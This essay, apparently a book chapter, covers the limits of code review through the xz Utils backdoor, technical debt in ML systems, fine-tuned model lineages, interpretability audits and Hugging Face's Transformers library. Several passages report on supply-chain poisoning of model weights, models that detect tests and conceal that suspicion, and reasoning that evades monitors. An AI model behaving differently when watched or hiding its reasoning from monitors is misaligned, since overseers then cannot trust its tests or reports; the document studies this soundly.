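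Bacchelli and Bird found that reviews rarely identified "deep, subtle, or 'macro' level issues", and they warned against relying on review to assure quality. Their evidence on this is indirect, because they did not follow a design through many reviews. Timing adds to the problem, because the author has usually finished the work by the time a pull request is open, and a reviewer who objects to the design is asking for most of it to be redone. Sadowski and colleagues found that teams at Google disagreed about whether to discuss design in code review. Some wanted the design nearly complete before the first review, while others wanted to settle it during the review.

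An automated check could measure the whole codebase after each change and block any pull request that took the propagation cost above, say, 10%. This would stop the drift, but the developer whose change crossed the limit would have to repair a problem that dozens of colleagues had helped to create. The team would also need to choose a sensible limit. Alternatively, the team could review the design separately from any change, as Fagan's teams did before they wrote the code. Someone would have to schedule this review, because no pull request will trigger it.

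### The xz Utils backdoor

Review can also fail because part of the software never appears in a readable diff. In 2024 an attacker used this weakness to hide a backdoor (code that gives an outsider access) in xz Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems rely on.

The xz project depended heavily on one person, Lasse Collin, who had helped design the file format in the 2000s and maintained the software as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless patches in October 2021. In 2022, other accounts, which were probably fake, complained about slow progress and pressed Collin to share control. Collin replied that he had long-term health problems and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan could merge changes directly by the end of 2022 and published a release for the first time in March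 2023.

Jia Tan was now one of the two people responsible for checking contributions, and he could add his own without waiting for Collin. This removed most of the protection that a second reader gives.

On 23 February 2024 he merged several test files that contained most of the hidden code. A compression library needs compressed files for its tests, including damaged ones, and nobody can read them as text. The project had long documented that many of its test files were made by hand and had no better source code than the files themselves. Even a careful reviewer would have seen little more than a few new binary files with plausible names.

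Accounts differ on whether the tests used the files. Freund (2024) wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that no test in that release used them. Tukaani, the project behind xz, later published review notes explaining that the test script picks up such files automatically. Either way, a test that unpacks a file would not reveal anything else hidden in it.

The files were harmless until a script extracted the code and built it into the library. Collin, writing as Larhzu (2024), confirmed that the public repository never contained this script, so someone could have read every merged change without seeing it. The script was only in the release packages, the bundles of source code that Jia Tan prepared and signed for Linux distributors. Such packages normally include some generated files that the repository lacks, so an extra script did not look suspicious.

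The target was the program that handles remote logins on many Linux systems. It does not use xz directly, but several distributors had modified it to use another library that did. A reviewer looking only at xz would have had little reason to think about logins. On 29 February, a developer working on that library proposed removing its direct link to xz, as part of a general effort to cut dependencies. The library's maintainers merged the change on 5 March. It would apparently have defeated the attack, but some distributors had already added the new version of xz to their test systems.

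Andres Freund found the backdoor by investigating slow logins, not through code review. He noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processing time, and in one test a failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, by which time the affected versions had reached mostly pre-release editions of Linux. The Intercept (2024) described the discovery as inadvertent.

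One part of the sabotage was in plain text. Jia Tan had put a stray dot at the start of a line in a build file, which stopped the build from detecting a Linux security feature. The project's history lists Collin as the committer, and he probably missed the dot. Small, readable diffs make problems easier to see, but reviewers can still miss them.

The attack was deliberate, so it is not evidence that ordinary projects decay in this way. But xz already had unreadable test files and differences between its packages and repository before the attacker arrived, and both are common in other projects. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the public repository the day before Freund's public warning, after he had privately alerted distributors.

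Collin then reviewed Jia Tan's commits from December 2022 onwards and published the finished notes two months after the warning. He judged most of the commits fine but found various ordinary mistakes. He left out the directory that holds the project's GitHub settings, which he had never reviewed. Where a series of commits had moved the same code several times, he thought it simplest to review only the final result.

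## Trained models as components that review does not reach, 2014–2026

xz Utils was almost entirely source code, apart from a few test data files that nobody could read. In a program built around a trained model, a file that nobody can read performs the main function. Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google described the resulting problems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, presented in short form at a workshop in 2014 and in full in 2015. They drew on the company's experience with machine learning, in which a program works out its behaviour from data. They argued that such systems have all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that arise because their behaviour also depends on data.

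### Changing anything changes everything

Encapsulation works best when programmers can state what a module should do, and they often use machine learning because they can't. For example, nobody has written a set of rules that separates good documents from bad ones in every case, so a team collects examples and trains a model on them. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that this lack of specifications undermines the usual way of building large systems, which is to divide a problem into parts and solve each one separately. A team can measure each model's accuracy, but it can't simply combine the accuracy of two models to learn how well they will work together.

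Sculley and colleagues summed up a related problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so if a team adds, removes or alters one, the model may use all the others differently after retraining. Changing the training settings or the choice of data can have a similar effect.

The quality score in the training program can serve as an example. Suppose a small model calculates the score from two inputs: x₁, a document's length, and x₂, the number of links to it from other websites. Both are measurements relative to the average, so zero means average. The true rule for a document's quality, y, is

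y = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

and both weights are 1. Longer documents also tend to attract more links, so x₂ rises by b = 0.8, on average, for each unit of x₁. In symbols, x₂ = b·x₁ + e, where e is the part of x₂ that length does not predict.

The team then loses its source of link counts. An engineer deletes x₂ from the list of inputs and retrains the model. Substituting for x₂ in the true rule gives

y = (w₁ + w₂·b)·x₁ + w₂·e

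The model no longer has any information about e, so its best weight for x₁ is w₁ + w₂·b = 1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.8. The weight on length has risen from 1 to 1.8, although nobody edited it and the change does not appear in the pull request.

Nobody has touched the line that drops documents scoring below 0.3 either, but it now removes different documents.

| Document | Length, x₁ | Links, x₂ | Score from both inputs | Score from length alone | Effect of the 0.3 threshold |
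|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with typical links for its length | 1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | Kept both times |
| Average length, many links | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 | Kept, then dropped |
| Long, few links | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.8 | Dropped, then kept |

A test of overall accuracy could easily miss this because, if the two inputs vary equally widely, length alone still accounts for 90% of the variation in quality. The new weight is also correct only while links keep rising with length at the same rate. If b fell to 0.2, each extra unit of length would predict 1.2 more units of quality, but the model would still use 1.8 until someone retrained it, while a model with both inputs would need no change.

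The size of the effect depends on b. If length and links were almost unrelated, with b = 0.05, the weight would move only to 1.05. "Everything" is therefore an exaggeration in many cases, and Sculley and colleagues did not measure how often large shifts occur.

Even correcting an error in an input can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose the team that supplies x₁, the length, had been recording it at half its true value. The model would have compensated in training by doubling the weight. If the team then fixes the error without telling anyone, length will count twice as much as it should. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a frozen copy of such an input until someone has checked the new version, though the copy may go out of date and keeping several versions adds maintenance work.

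Engineers can train several separate models and combine their answers, which keeps the training of each one isolated. But this can create a new dependency, because improving individual models can make the combined answers worse if the models start making the same mistakes. Suppose three models vote on each of 100 documents and each model is wrong about a different ten. The majority is always right. Engineers then improve two of the models until each is wrong about only five documents, but both are wrong about the same five. The majority is now wrong about those five.

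### Dependencies that an import check misses

Reusing a model's output can cause other problems. Suppose the quality model scores legal documents 0.5 too low. A team that needs legal documents quickly trains a small second model, which takes the first model's score and learns to add 0.5 for legal documents. Later, the owners of the first model fix the fault, and the final scores for legal documents become 0.5 too high. Sculley and colleagues call this a correction cascade. If several corrections are stacked, a team can reach a deadlock in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend teaching the original model to recognise the special case, or accepting the extra work of a separate model.

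The owners in this example may know about the second model but not about a colleague who finds the scores in a log file and uses them to decide which websites to download next. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. The owners can't warn them before changing the scores, even though a change may affect their work. A change may also affect the model itself, because the scores now influence which documents the team collects, and some of those documents will train the next version. Restricting access to the scores would at least force people to ask for them.

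An automated check of module imports would find none of these links, because the teams exchange files of numbers and do not import each other's code. Compilers and similar tools can list code dependencies, but comparable tools for data were far less common when Sculley and colleagues wrote. Google did have one that let engineers label their data sources and then checked that every dependency had a label.

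Without such a list, teams tend to keep inputs they no longer need. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a shop that changes its product numbering and leaves both the old and new numbers in its model's inputs. New products have only a new number, but the model still relies on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers. In a pull request, that deletion would look like sensible tidying. Teams can avoid this by retraining the model without each input in turn and removing any that make little difference. This is slow, but it finds unneeded inputs before a change like this one affects the model.

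Much of the system around a trained model is ordinary text that a reviewer can read. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. Glue code ties a system to the quirks of one package, but wrapping the package in a common interface makes it easier to replace. The code that defines a model's structure also needs upkeep.

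A model's configuration can have more lines than its code. It may have to account for one input that was wrong for four days in September, another that does not exist before 7 October, and a third that makes the model too slow when used with a fourth. Sculley and colleagues found that engineers often treated configuration as an afterthought. They recommended keeping it in the repository, giving it full code review, and making it easy to see how two models' settings differ. They also warned about old experiments that remain in the code as unused branches. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

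Good engineering can therefore reduce part of this debt. *The High Cost of Maintaining Machine Learning Systems* (KDnuggets, 2015), a review of the workshop version, expressed hope that better design could reduce entanglement between inputs, but less hope of reducing the coupling between the people who collect the data, prepare it and tune the model. If that coupling is inherent in machine learning, a team may have to accept the debt or give up the task.

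### Microsoft's experience

Four years later, Amershi, Begel and colleagues (2019) came to similar conclusions about Microsoft in *Software Engineering for Machine Learning*. They interviewed 14 people there, mostly in senior roles, and sent a questionnaire to 4,195 members of internal mailing lists about AI, of whom 551 replied. They concluded that models are harder to keep separate than ordinary modules, partly because models are difficult to extend. An engineer could not combine a language model for English with a separately built model for ordering pizza and expect them to work. Someone would have to develop and train the two together.

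The example now looks dated because a single general-purpose language model can take a pizza order in English or French. Developers achieved this by training one model on a very broad range of text, not by plugging an English module into a pizza module, so joining separate models remains difficult.

Amershi and colleagues also found that models affect each other even when their code is separate. When one model uses another's results, training fits it to those results, so the teams that own the two models have to work closely together. They lose the independence that Parnas expected modules to give separate groups.

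Trained models are also harder to reuse than software libraries. A programmer can adapt a library with skills she already has, but Amershi and colleagues point out that retraining a model requires different skills and new data, which can take as much work to collect as the original developers' data did.

The Microsoft study is only partly independent support for the Google paper, because Amershi and colleagues knew that paper and cited it. Their conclusions about modules come from their synthesis of the survey, the interviews and discussions with experts. They did not measure how often one model's update broke another, and the respondents chose to take part. Still, engineers at two companies with very different products recognised the same problem.

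### What a change to the weights looks like

People change models in small steps that take little compute, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a smaller, specialised set of data. An adapter reduces the compute needed by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of extra weights.

A language model stores most of its weights in large tables. Suppose one of these, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. An adapter of rank 16 adds two thin tables: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Each contains 65,536 numbers, so the adapter has 131,072, or about 0.8% as many as W. The model then uses

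W + B·A

in place of W. Multiplying B by A gives a table the same size as W, in which every entry is the sum of 16 products. The small adapter can therefore alter all 16.8 million weights at once.

Reading this adapter at one number per second would take about 36 hours, but its numbers mean as little on their own as any other weights. A reviewer could follow a Chinese article through three lines of code in the word filter, but can't follow one through the adapter by hand to see what the model will write about it.

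A line-by-line comparison of two adapters can be misleading. If an engineer doubles every number in B and halves every number in A, the product B·A stays the same, so the model behaves exactly as before even though every line of the file has changed.

A reviewer can still read the training code, the settings and at least a sample of the data. Doing so would have caught the missing Chinese documents. But a reviewer can't always tell from the data what a model will learn. Researchers have made models misbehave broadly by fine-tuning them on a narrow set of bad examples, and have found that models can pick up preferences from data that seems unrelated to those preferences.

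Attackers can exploit this. Stalnaker, in *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, lists several known methods, including tampering with weights, planting harmful training data, and hiding malicious software in a weights file so that the software reassembles itself when the model runs. Jia Tan needed a plausible excuse for adding unreadable files to xz Utils, but someone who publishes a model does not, because every model includes unreadable files.

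### Family trees of models

Most people who fine-tune a model start with somebody else's. They often find it on Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing models and datasets, and publish the result there for others to adapt. They may also merge models, usually by averaging their weights, or quantize one, storing its weights less precisely to save memory.

These steps produce large family trees. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses a July 2025 snapshot of Hugging Face with about 1.86 million models and 3.02 million recorded links between parents and children. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) describes sprawling lineages that vary widely in size and shape. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) examines a family of 143 models based on Qwen 2.5-7B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Some are the product of several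 merges. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a version that follows instructions, had more links to other members than the original model or any other, so a flaw in it could spread to many descendants.

Models at the end of long chains of adaptation are used less than their number might suggest. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of downloads went to models that had been through at least two rounds of adaptation. Many models on Hugging Face may have hardly any users.

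Fixes also spread differently among models than among programs. When a programmer fixes a shared library, other programs can get the fix by updating to the new version. A fine-tuned model has its own altered copy of its parent's weights, so a correction to the parent does not reach it unless someone repeats the fine-tuning. An adapter is a separate file, but its developers trained it to work with one particular set of the original model's weights. If the original model's owners release different weights, the adapter's developers have to test it again and perhaps retrain it.

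Merging joins models that different people trained, but it works mainly when the models are closely related, because averaging two tables of weights is meaningful only if corresponding weights serve roughly the same function. It therefore contradicts Amershi and colleagues less than it appears to. Merging also makes responsibility harder to trace. If two models are merged and each is already a merge of two others, a fault could come from any of the four earlier models or from the averaging.

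Anyone tracing a fault in a model needs a record of its parent models. Hugging Face relies on model owners to provide this record, usually in a model card, a page that describes how the model was made and what it is for. Stalnaker collected the records of 760,460 models in July 2024 and found many gaps.

| Finding | Figure |
|---|---|
| Models that declared a licence in a form software can read | 37.8% |
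| References to a parent model that left out its owner's name | 16,477 |
| References to a training dataset that matched no public dataset on the site | 34,159 |
| References to a parent model that matched no known model | 2,501 |
| Models that named themselves as their own parent | 675 |

Without the owner's name, a reference to a model can be ambiguous because model names are not unique. A developer who writes "roberta-base" probably means the well-known model from Facebook's AI team, but 39 others had the same name. More than 5,600 models shared the name "ppo-LunarLander-v2". Owners also rename models, and references to the old name do not update automatically.

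Popular models were not always better documented. One image model from OpenAI had about 5.8 million downloads and an almost empty model card. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* found that derived models tend to have shorter model cards than their parent models, with more templated and automatically generated text.

Some of the figures in the table are small compared with 760,460 models, and Hugging Face could prevent many of the errors by requiring unique identifiers. A simple check could reject any model that names itself as its parent. Missing information is more serious because nobody can count the parents that owners never declared. Stalnaker therefore treats the resulting family tree as incomplete.

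### Substitutes for reading

Since nobody can review weights by reading them, developers judge a new model mainly by testing its behaviour. Sculley and colleagues recommend comparing a model's predictions with what happens. If a filter marks 30% of messages as spam but users report only 20%, something has probably changed. This test is easy to run, but a useless model can pass it by marking messages at random at the right rate, so Sculley and colleagues also suggest breaking the results down by category. A team that measured its language model's performance separately for each language would soon notice that the model's Chinese was poor.

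Behavioural tests cover only the situations that someone thought to include. A capable language model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make passing weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

Provenance records, which state where a model came from and how its developers trained it, can help a team decide what to test. If the record names a parent model with a known fault, the team can test for it. A complete record might also let someone else repeat the training, though Sculley and colleagues note that randomness and parallel processing make it hard to get exactly the same result. But even a perfect record would not show what the model learned.

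Comparing the new model with the old one addresses that question more directly, and is the nearest equivalent to reading a diff. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists a May 2026 paper by Kocher, West and colleagues about a method called Diff Mining. The method picks out the tokens most characteristic of a model's fine-tuning and groups them, so that a person or an AI agent can infer what the fine-tuning was for. In tests on models with deliberately added biases, it found more than a third of the biases without guidance on where to look. This is useful when the alternative is guessing what to test, but the method may miss over half the changes, so it can't establish that a model is free of unwanted ones.

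Developers can also train the model to describe the change. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* introduced introspection adapters, which train a language model to report behaviours it learned during fine-tuning. These reports are much easier to read than weights, but a reviewer who uses them has to rely on the model under review and on an adapter that nobody can read either.

### Interpretability as a form of review

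Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. If they could explain it fully, a reviewer might be able to read a model much as a programmer reads code.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn some of this activity into words. The method uses activations, the temporary numbers a model calculates as it processes a piece of text. It starts with two copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry useful information about the original numbers.

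The training does not directly require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions read as plausible explanations and became more informative as training went on. The researchers checked their main examples with other methods.

Anthropic used the technique to audit its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The model had sometimes replied in Russian for no apparent reason, and according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, Anthropic traced this to malformed fine-tuning data by using the technique to look inside the model. This is closer to debugging than to review, because a reviewer has to examine a change before any symptoms appear.

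The same audit also measured how often the model suspected it was being tested, which affects how far people can trust behavioural tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions suggested that the model suspected a test more than 5% of the time. In seven of those ten, its output never mentioned this. The method also gave false alarms about 4% of the time on ordinary use, so a rate just above 5% is weak evidence by itself. The result is more convincing because the measured suspicion changed as predicted when the researchers made the tests more realistic.

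*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has since changed its priorities. The team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully by breaking the networks into components and describing how these interact, but this has proved difficult. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words. Tools that translate activations into text already support Anthropic's monitors for deployed models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

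*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and colleagues, describes a similar shift by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier, from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving practical problems and measuring the results. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* goes further and argues that more than a decade of work on neurons and circuits suggests the approach may never translate into practice.

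Not everyone in the field has become more pessimistic. Researchers had found individual neurons, the small units of a network, that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, such as responding to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack ideas together arbitrarily. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that they misread this early evidence because of faults in one early model's design and in the tools of the time. After fixing the design, Cammarata could easily interpret at least 99% of the neurons in that model's last layer, where researchers had previously understood almost none.

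Cammarata also looked at Qwen3-32B, a much larger language model. He counted each neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimated that about 90% of these responses had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

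These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns that they depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses the audit includes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that outsiders can't know whether the methods work on AI labs' private models, although some of the work probably carries over.

Even if Cammarata is right, a list of what each neuron does would not be a review. A programmer can understand every function in a codebase and still not know why the system fails when the failure comes from how the functions interact. Cammarata's results make it more plausible that people will eventually be able to trace those interactions. For now, interpretability can help an auditor investigate a suspicion about a model, but no team has shown that it can approve a change to the weights by reading what changed.

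### Models behind a stable interface

A software designer might reply that nobody needs to read the weights because the model is encapsulated, which is normally considered good design. A program that uses a language model typically sends it text and receives text in return. The team can switch to a new version by changing one name in a configuration file, without editing any other module. Parnas's indexing program hid its method of storing lines in much the same way.

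The interface specifies the form of the exchange between a model and the rest of the program, so the model's owner can change its size, the hardware it runs on or the way it stores its weights, and the program will still run. But other modules also rely on how the model behaves, and the interface leaves most of that unstated.

Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a 2026 language model, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, also from 2026, is less useful to a monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a company uses a program to flag signs of deception in a model's written reasoning, the program might miss more of them after upgrading the model. It would produce no error message, because the text would still be in the right format.

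These two comparisons show that a model's behaviour can change while its interface stays the same, even in a property that matters for safety. They cover only one kind of behaviour, and neither measures how often an upgrade causes trouble in a program that depends on the model. In both cases the developer looked for the change and published it, which gives customers a chance to adapt.

A better model can also cause trouble by making different mistakes. Suppose an old version misreads 10 invoices in every 100, always from the same ten suppliers, and the team has written code to correct them. The new version misreads only 7, but 4 of those come from other suppliers, so the system goes from no uncorrected mistakes to 4 even though the model has improved. Amershi and colleagues describe such incompatible updates, in which new mistakes break other parts that rely on the model.

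Ordinary code has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Parnas accidentally revealed the order in which his rotation module listed its lines, and another programmer could have come to depend on it. As the title of their paper suggests, Kästner and colleagues regard models as an extreme case of a familiar problem, in which parts that work separately interfere when combined. But Parnas could find his mistake by reading the specification and correct it there. Nobody has a full specification for a language model, so its users discover what they were relying on when the model changes.

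Teams that use a trained model can protect themselves by treating a change of model version as a change to the whole system, even though the diff is one line long. That means running the tests of every program that uses the model, including the monitors, and comparing the two versions on real examples. A team that can't do this for every release can stay on a fixed version. It then keeps the behaviour it has tested, including the known faults, and the next upgrade will bring more changes at once.

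## Keeping a library of 400 model architectures maintainable, 2018–2026

Using a model's weights requires a program that performs the right calculation with them. That program is ordinary code, which people can read and review. The design of the calculation is the model's architecture, and developers can train many models that share one architecture. Transformers, a free Python library from Hugging Face, collects code for these architectures. It grew out of a 2018 package called pytorch-pretrained-bert, according to Montalvo‑Leroux's *PyTorch × Transformers Journey*.

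Hugging Face's Transformers library grew from 40 architectures to more than 400 in five years, and people now install it over 3 million times a day, according to *Transformers v5* (2025). Hugging Face's *Maintain the unmaintainable* (2025) says the library has a million lines of Python, which a small team maintains with help from hundreds of volunteers. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about two and a half years of full-time work to read all the code.

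### One model, one file

A well-known rule of programming is "don't repeat yourself". If 70 files contain the same function, a programmer who finds a mistake in it has to correct all 70 copies and may miss some. If the function is in one shared module, she corrects it once.

Transformers deliberately broke the rule against repeating code. *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Hugging Face's 2022 defence of the design, explains that each model's file had to contain all the code needed to run that model. By then the team had copied the code for attention, the step in which a model computes how strongly each token should affect the others, more than 50 times. The team usually rejected pull requests that moved such code into a shared file.

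One reason was to protect contributors and reviewers from coupling between models. A volunteer who understands one model can fix it without breaking a hundred others, and a reviewer can easily see that no other model has changed. Hugging Face also assumed that many users read and modify the code, and pointed to more than 10,000 forks (personal copies of the repository) as evidence. This evidence is weak, because people also fork a repository to submit a pull request.

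In 2020 a programmer might reasonably have made BERT's version of attention the standard one for every model. Researchers then published models that handled word positions differently, or split long texts into chunks in several incompatible ways. Each time, the team would have had to extend the shared function or add another beside it. But researchers rarely alter a model's design after they publish it, so the team seldom needs to make the same change in every model.

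Parnas had advised designers to hide the decisions that are likely to change. In Transformers, the code for each published model was fairly stable, but nobody could settle the common interface in advance. Repeating code therefore made more sense here than it would in a payroll system, where a new tax rule has to apply everywhere at once.

Hugging Face named two drawbacks of the policy. Without shared code, it was harder to make every model work in the same way for users, so the project ran about 20,000 tests a day to check. It was also hard to add research that improved one component of every model. The team would have had to change all the existing models or add more than 100 new files, and it generally did neither.

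A forum user writing as drinkingsomuchcoffee objected that the wish for editable code is no reason to ban sharing, because anyone who wants to modify a shared function can paste it into their own file and edit it there. This objection addresses the argument about users who want to experiment, but not the worry that a volunteer's fix to a shared function might break models she has never used.

### Keeping the copies in step

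Some copies did need to stay identical, because when a newer model reuses a layer from an older one, a mistake in the older layer is probably in both. The project therefore put a comment above each copy naming its source.

Hugging Face's *Checks on a Pull Request* gives the example of RoBERTa, a model based on BERT. A comment above RoBERTa's attention code marks it as "Copied from" BERT's, with "Bert" replaced by "Roberta". When someone opens a pull request, an automated check makes the same replacement in the original code and fails if the result differs from the copy.

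Suppose a maintainer corrects a mistake in BERT's code. She runs a repair command that rewrites every marked copy to match, and her diff shows all the models the correction affects. If one of them should stay as it was, she can remove its marker. If the models had all called one shared function, the correction would still have changed them all, but the diff would have shown only the edit to that function.

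The markers kept copies consistent but did not make the library smaller. Each new model still added hundreds of lines that Hugging Face considered largely boilerplate. One short function, used to represent word order, appears in more than 70 model files. The markers also worked only when a class or function was identical to the original apart from names, so a contributor who needed to change one line in a long function had to copy the rest without that protection.

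### Writing only the differences

In September 2024, Hugging Face merged *modular transformers*, which separated the code contributors write from the code users read. A contributor now writes a short "modular" file containing only what differs from existing models, and a converter generates the full model file.

Hugging Face's *Add a model with modular transformers* shows how to add a model to the library, using the example of Olmo2, a language model that closely resembles its predecessor, Olmo. The contributor first looks for the most similar model already in the library. For each unchanged part, she writes two lines that name the new part and the old one it copies. For a part that differs, she names the old one and writes only the functions that need to change.

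The part of Olmo2 that rescales numbers as they pass through the model differs by a single line from the version in Llama, Meta's family of models. Olmo2 multiplies the numbers by a weight before rounding them to a less precise format, while Llama rounds first. A reviewer could easily miss this difference in a fully copied file. Cuenca (2026), in *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers*, even labels the two versions identical in a simplified example.

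The contributor then runs the converter. It copies the old code, changes the names and adds any parts that the copied code needs, including some that don't appear in her file. The result is one complete file with no links to the code of other models. Nobody should edit it by hand, because the converter will overwrite the edits the next time it runs.

Reviewers read the short file, which Hugging Face's *Philosophy* calls the shard: "Maintainers review the shard; users hack the expanded file."

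| | Modular file | Generated model file |
|---|---|---|
| Written by | The contributor | The converter |
| Main readers | Reviewers and maintainers | Users |
| Runs when someone uses or tests the model | No | Yes |
| Counts towards Hugging Face's measure of maintenance | Yes | No |

Reviewing one file and running another could be risky. In the xz attack, a harmful script was in the release packages but not in the public repository. Hugging Face keeps both files in its repository, and its *Pull request checks* describes a check that the generated files are up to date. A reviewer still has to trust the converter and know what is in the older model.

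In a modular file, the instruction for removing an inherited setting deletes only the line that creates the setting. Any other code that uses the setting stays in the generated file. A reviewer who reads only the modular file will see the deletion and may not realise that this code remains. The tests run the generated file, so they may catch the problem if they reach the leftover code.

### The fifteenfold claim

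Hugging Face reports that the code its maintainers must maintain has grown about 15 times more slowly since it introduced the modular system. In the project's history, model files grew by about 362 lines a day before the change and about 25 lines a day afterwards, a ratio of about 14.5. The later figure counts a model's modular file, if it has one, and leaves out the generated file.

A Hugging Face post announcing these results described this as cutting "maintenance cost by ~15×", which is a much broader claim. The project did not measure hours of work, review time or the number of faults. Hugging Face acknowledges that lines of code are not a direct measure of complexity, but argues that they correlate with review effort and the risk of a change.

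Even as a count of lines, the comparison probably overstates the new system's improvement. The earlier figure includes copied code that reviewers could already skim because a marker guaranteed it matched the original. Conversions of old models may also lower the later figure. If someone replaces a hand-written file of 1,000 lines with a modular file of 100 lines and a generated file of 1,000, the count falls by 900 while the repository grows by 100. The count also dropped sharply near the end of the period, when the team removed support for two other software frameworks, and Hugging Face does not state whether the figure of 25 lines a day includes that drop.

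The remaining lines may also take longer to review. A reviewer can quickly read two lines that copy a part from Llama, but to judge whether they are right, the reviewer has to know Llama's code and how the new model differs from Llama.

Contributors clearly write far less code for each model. According to Cuenca, the total typically falls from over 6,000 lines to about 200. Reviews are therefore very likely to be faster, but the evidence can't show whether they are fifteen times faster or, for example, three times.

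The modular system also brought back some of the coupling that the original policy avoided. Many text models now take parts from Llama, so an edit to Llama's code can change all of them when someone next runs the converter. This makes Llama a hub like the one described earlier. Contributors are told not to alter an existing model just to make it easier for a new one to copy. Many models that handle images have no such hub, and several older models still have no modular file.

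The team now lets models share general-purpose code, but keeps code specific to a model's behaviour in that model's file. For example, there are several fast ways to calculate attention, which differ mainly in how they use the hardware. Each model file keeps one simple, readable version, and a central list holds the faster ones. A programmer can therefore still find out what a model calculates by reading one file.

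### Removing 231,000 lines

Transformers once supported PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, three frameworks that carry out a model's calculations. Supporting all three meant writing and testing some models more than once. Hugging Face announced in December 2025 that version 5 would support only PyTorch.

Cuenca reports that this removed 231,000 lines, not counting documentation, and changed about 1,000 files. At the old rate of 362 lines a day, the model files would have taken about 21 months to add that many. Large codebases can therefore shrink when their owners decide to support less. Belady and Lehman's law of increasing complexity allows for such deliberate work.

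Code for preparing images also no longer had to work with several frameworks, and Hugging Face reports that it now runs up to 20 times faster.

The change mainly affected people who used the other two frameworks. Cuenca's slides put the share "already on PyTorch" at over 90%, so the affected minority may have been as large as a tenth, though the slides don't specify whether the figure counts users, models or something else. Those users could stay on version 4 of Transformers, but Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* explains that version 4 needs the older series of the software that downloads models, while version 5 needs the newer one. Hugging Face is working with developers in the JAX community to keep its models compatible with their tools.

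Hugging Face had previously tried a gentler way to reduce its maintenance work. It selected models that were at least a year old and had fewer than 1,000 unique downloads in the past month, and kept their code in the library but stopped testing it or accepting changes to it. This saves maintainers' time without shrinking the library, which is another reason to be wary of measuring maintenance work by code size. People who still use these models have to find and fix new faults themselves.

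### Breakage between versions

One of the project's principles is never to break the public parts of the library. Hugging Face gives this as a reason for careful review, since the team can't correct a poor design after merging it without breaking other people's programs.

Updates to the Transformers library do break working code. In the forum thread *Looks like the new transformer 4.49.0 has some issues*, a self-described beginner reports that a working app failed after a simple refresh. The error message showed a mismatch between two sets of numbers stored at different precisions. The user tried older versions of several other packages before finding that returning to Transformers 4.48.3 solved the problem. Another user replied that functions quite commonly change between versions. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but the project's release notes describe many more changes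 that could cause trouble.

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5 release notes*, for the library's first major release in five years, list many breaking changes. The maintainers usually give a reason. They dropped some attention features because only a few old models supported them. One of these features was "barely used" but added a lot of complexity. They changed what one function returns because the old result was inconvenient and they had kept it only for compatibility. They also removed several training settings without the usual warning period because few people used them.

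These are sensible reasons for a team with too much code to maintain, but a rarely used feature can be essential to the few programs that rely on it. The team was more cautious when it expected a change to affect many people. In version 4.56.0 it shortened the name of a common setting from "torch_dtype" to "dtype", and Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.56.0* says the old name will work for as long as users need it.

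Other projects now have to account for the differences between Transformers versions 4 and 5. LMMs Engine's *Transformers 5.0 Migration Guide* lists one model that needs version 5.3.0 or later and another that works only below 5.0.0, so a single installation can't train both. VeOmni supports only version 5.9.0, according to its *Transformers v5 Notes*.

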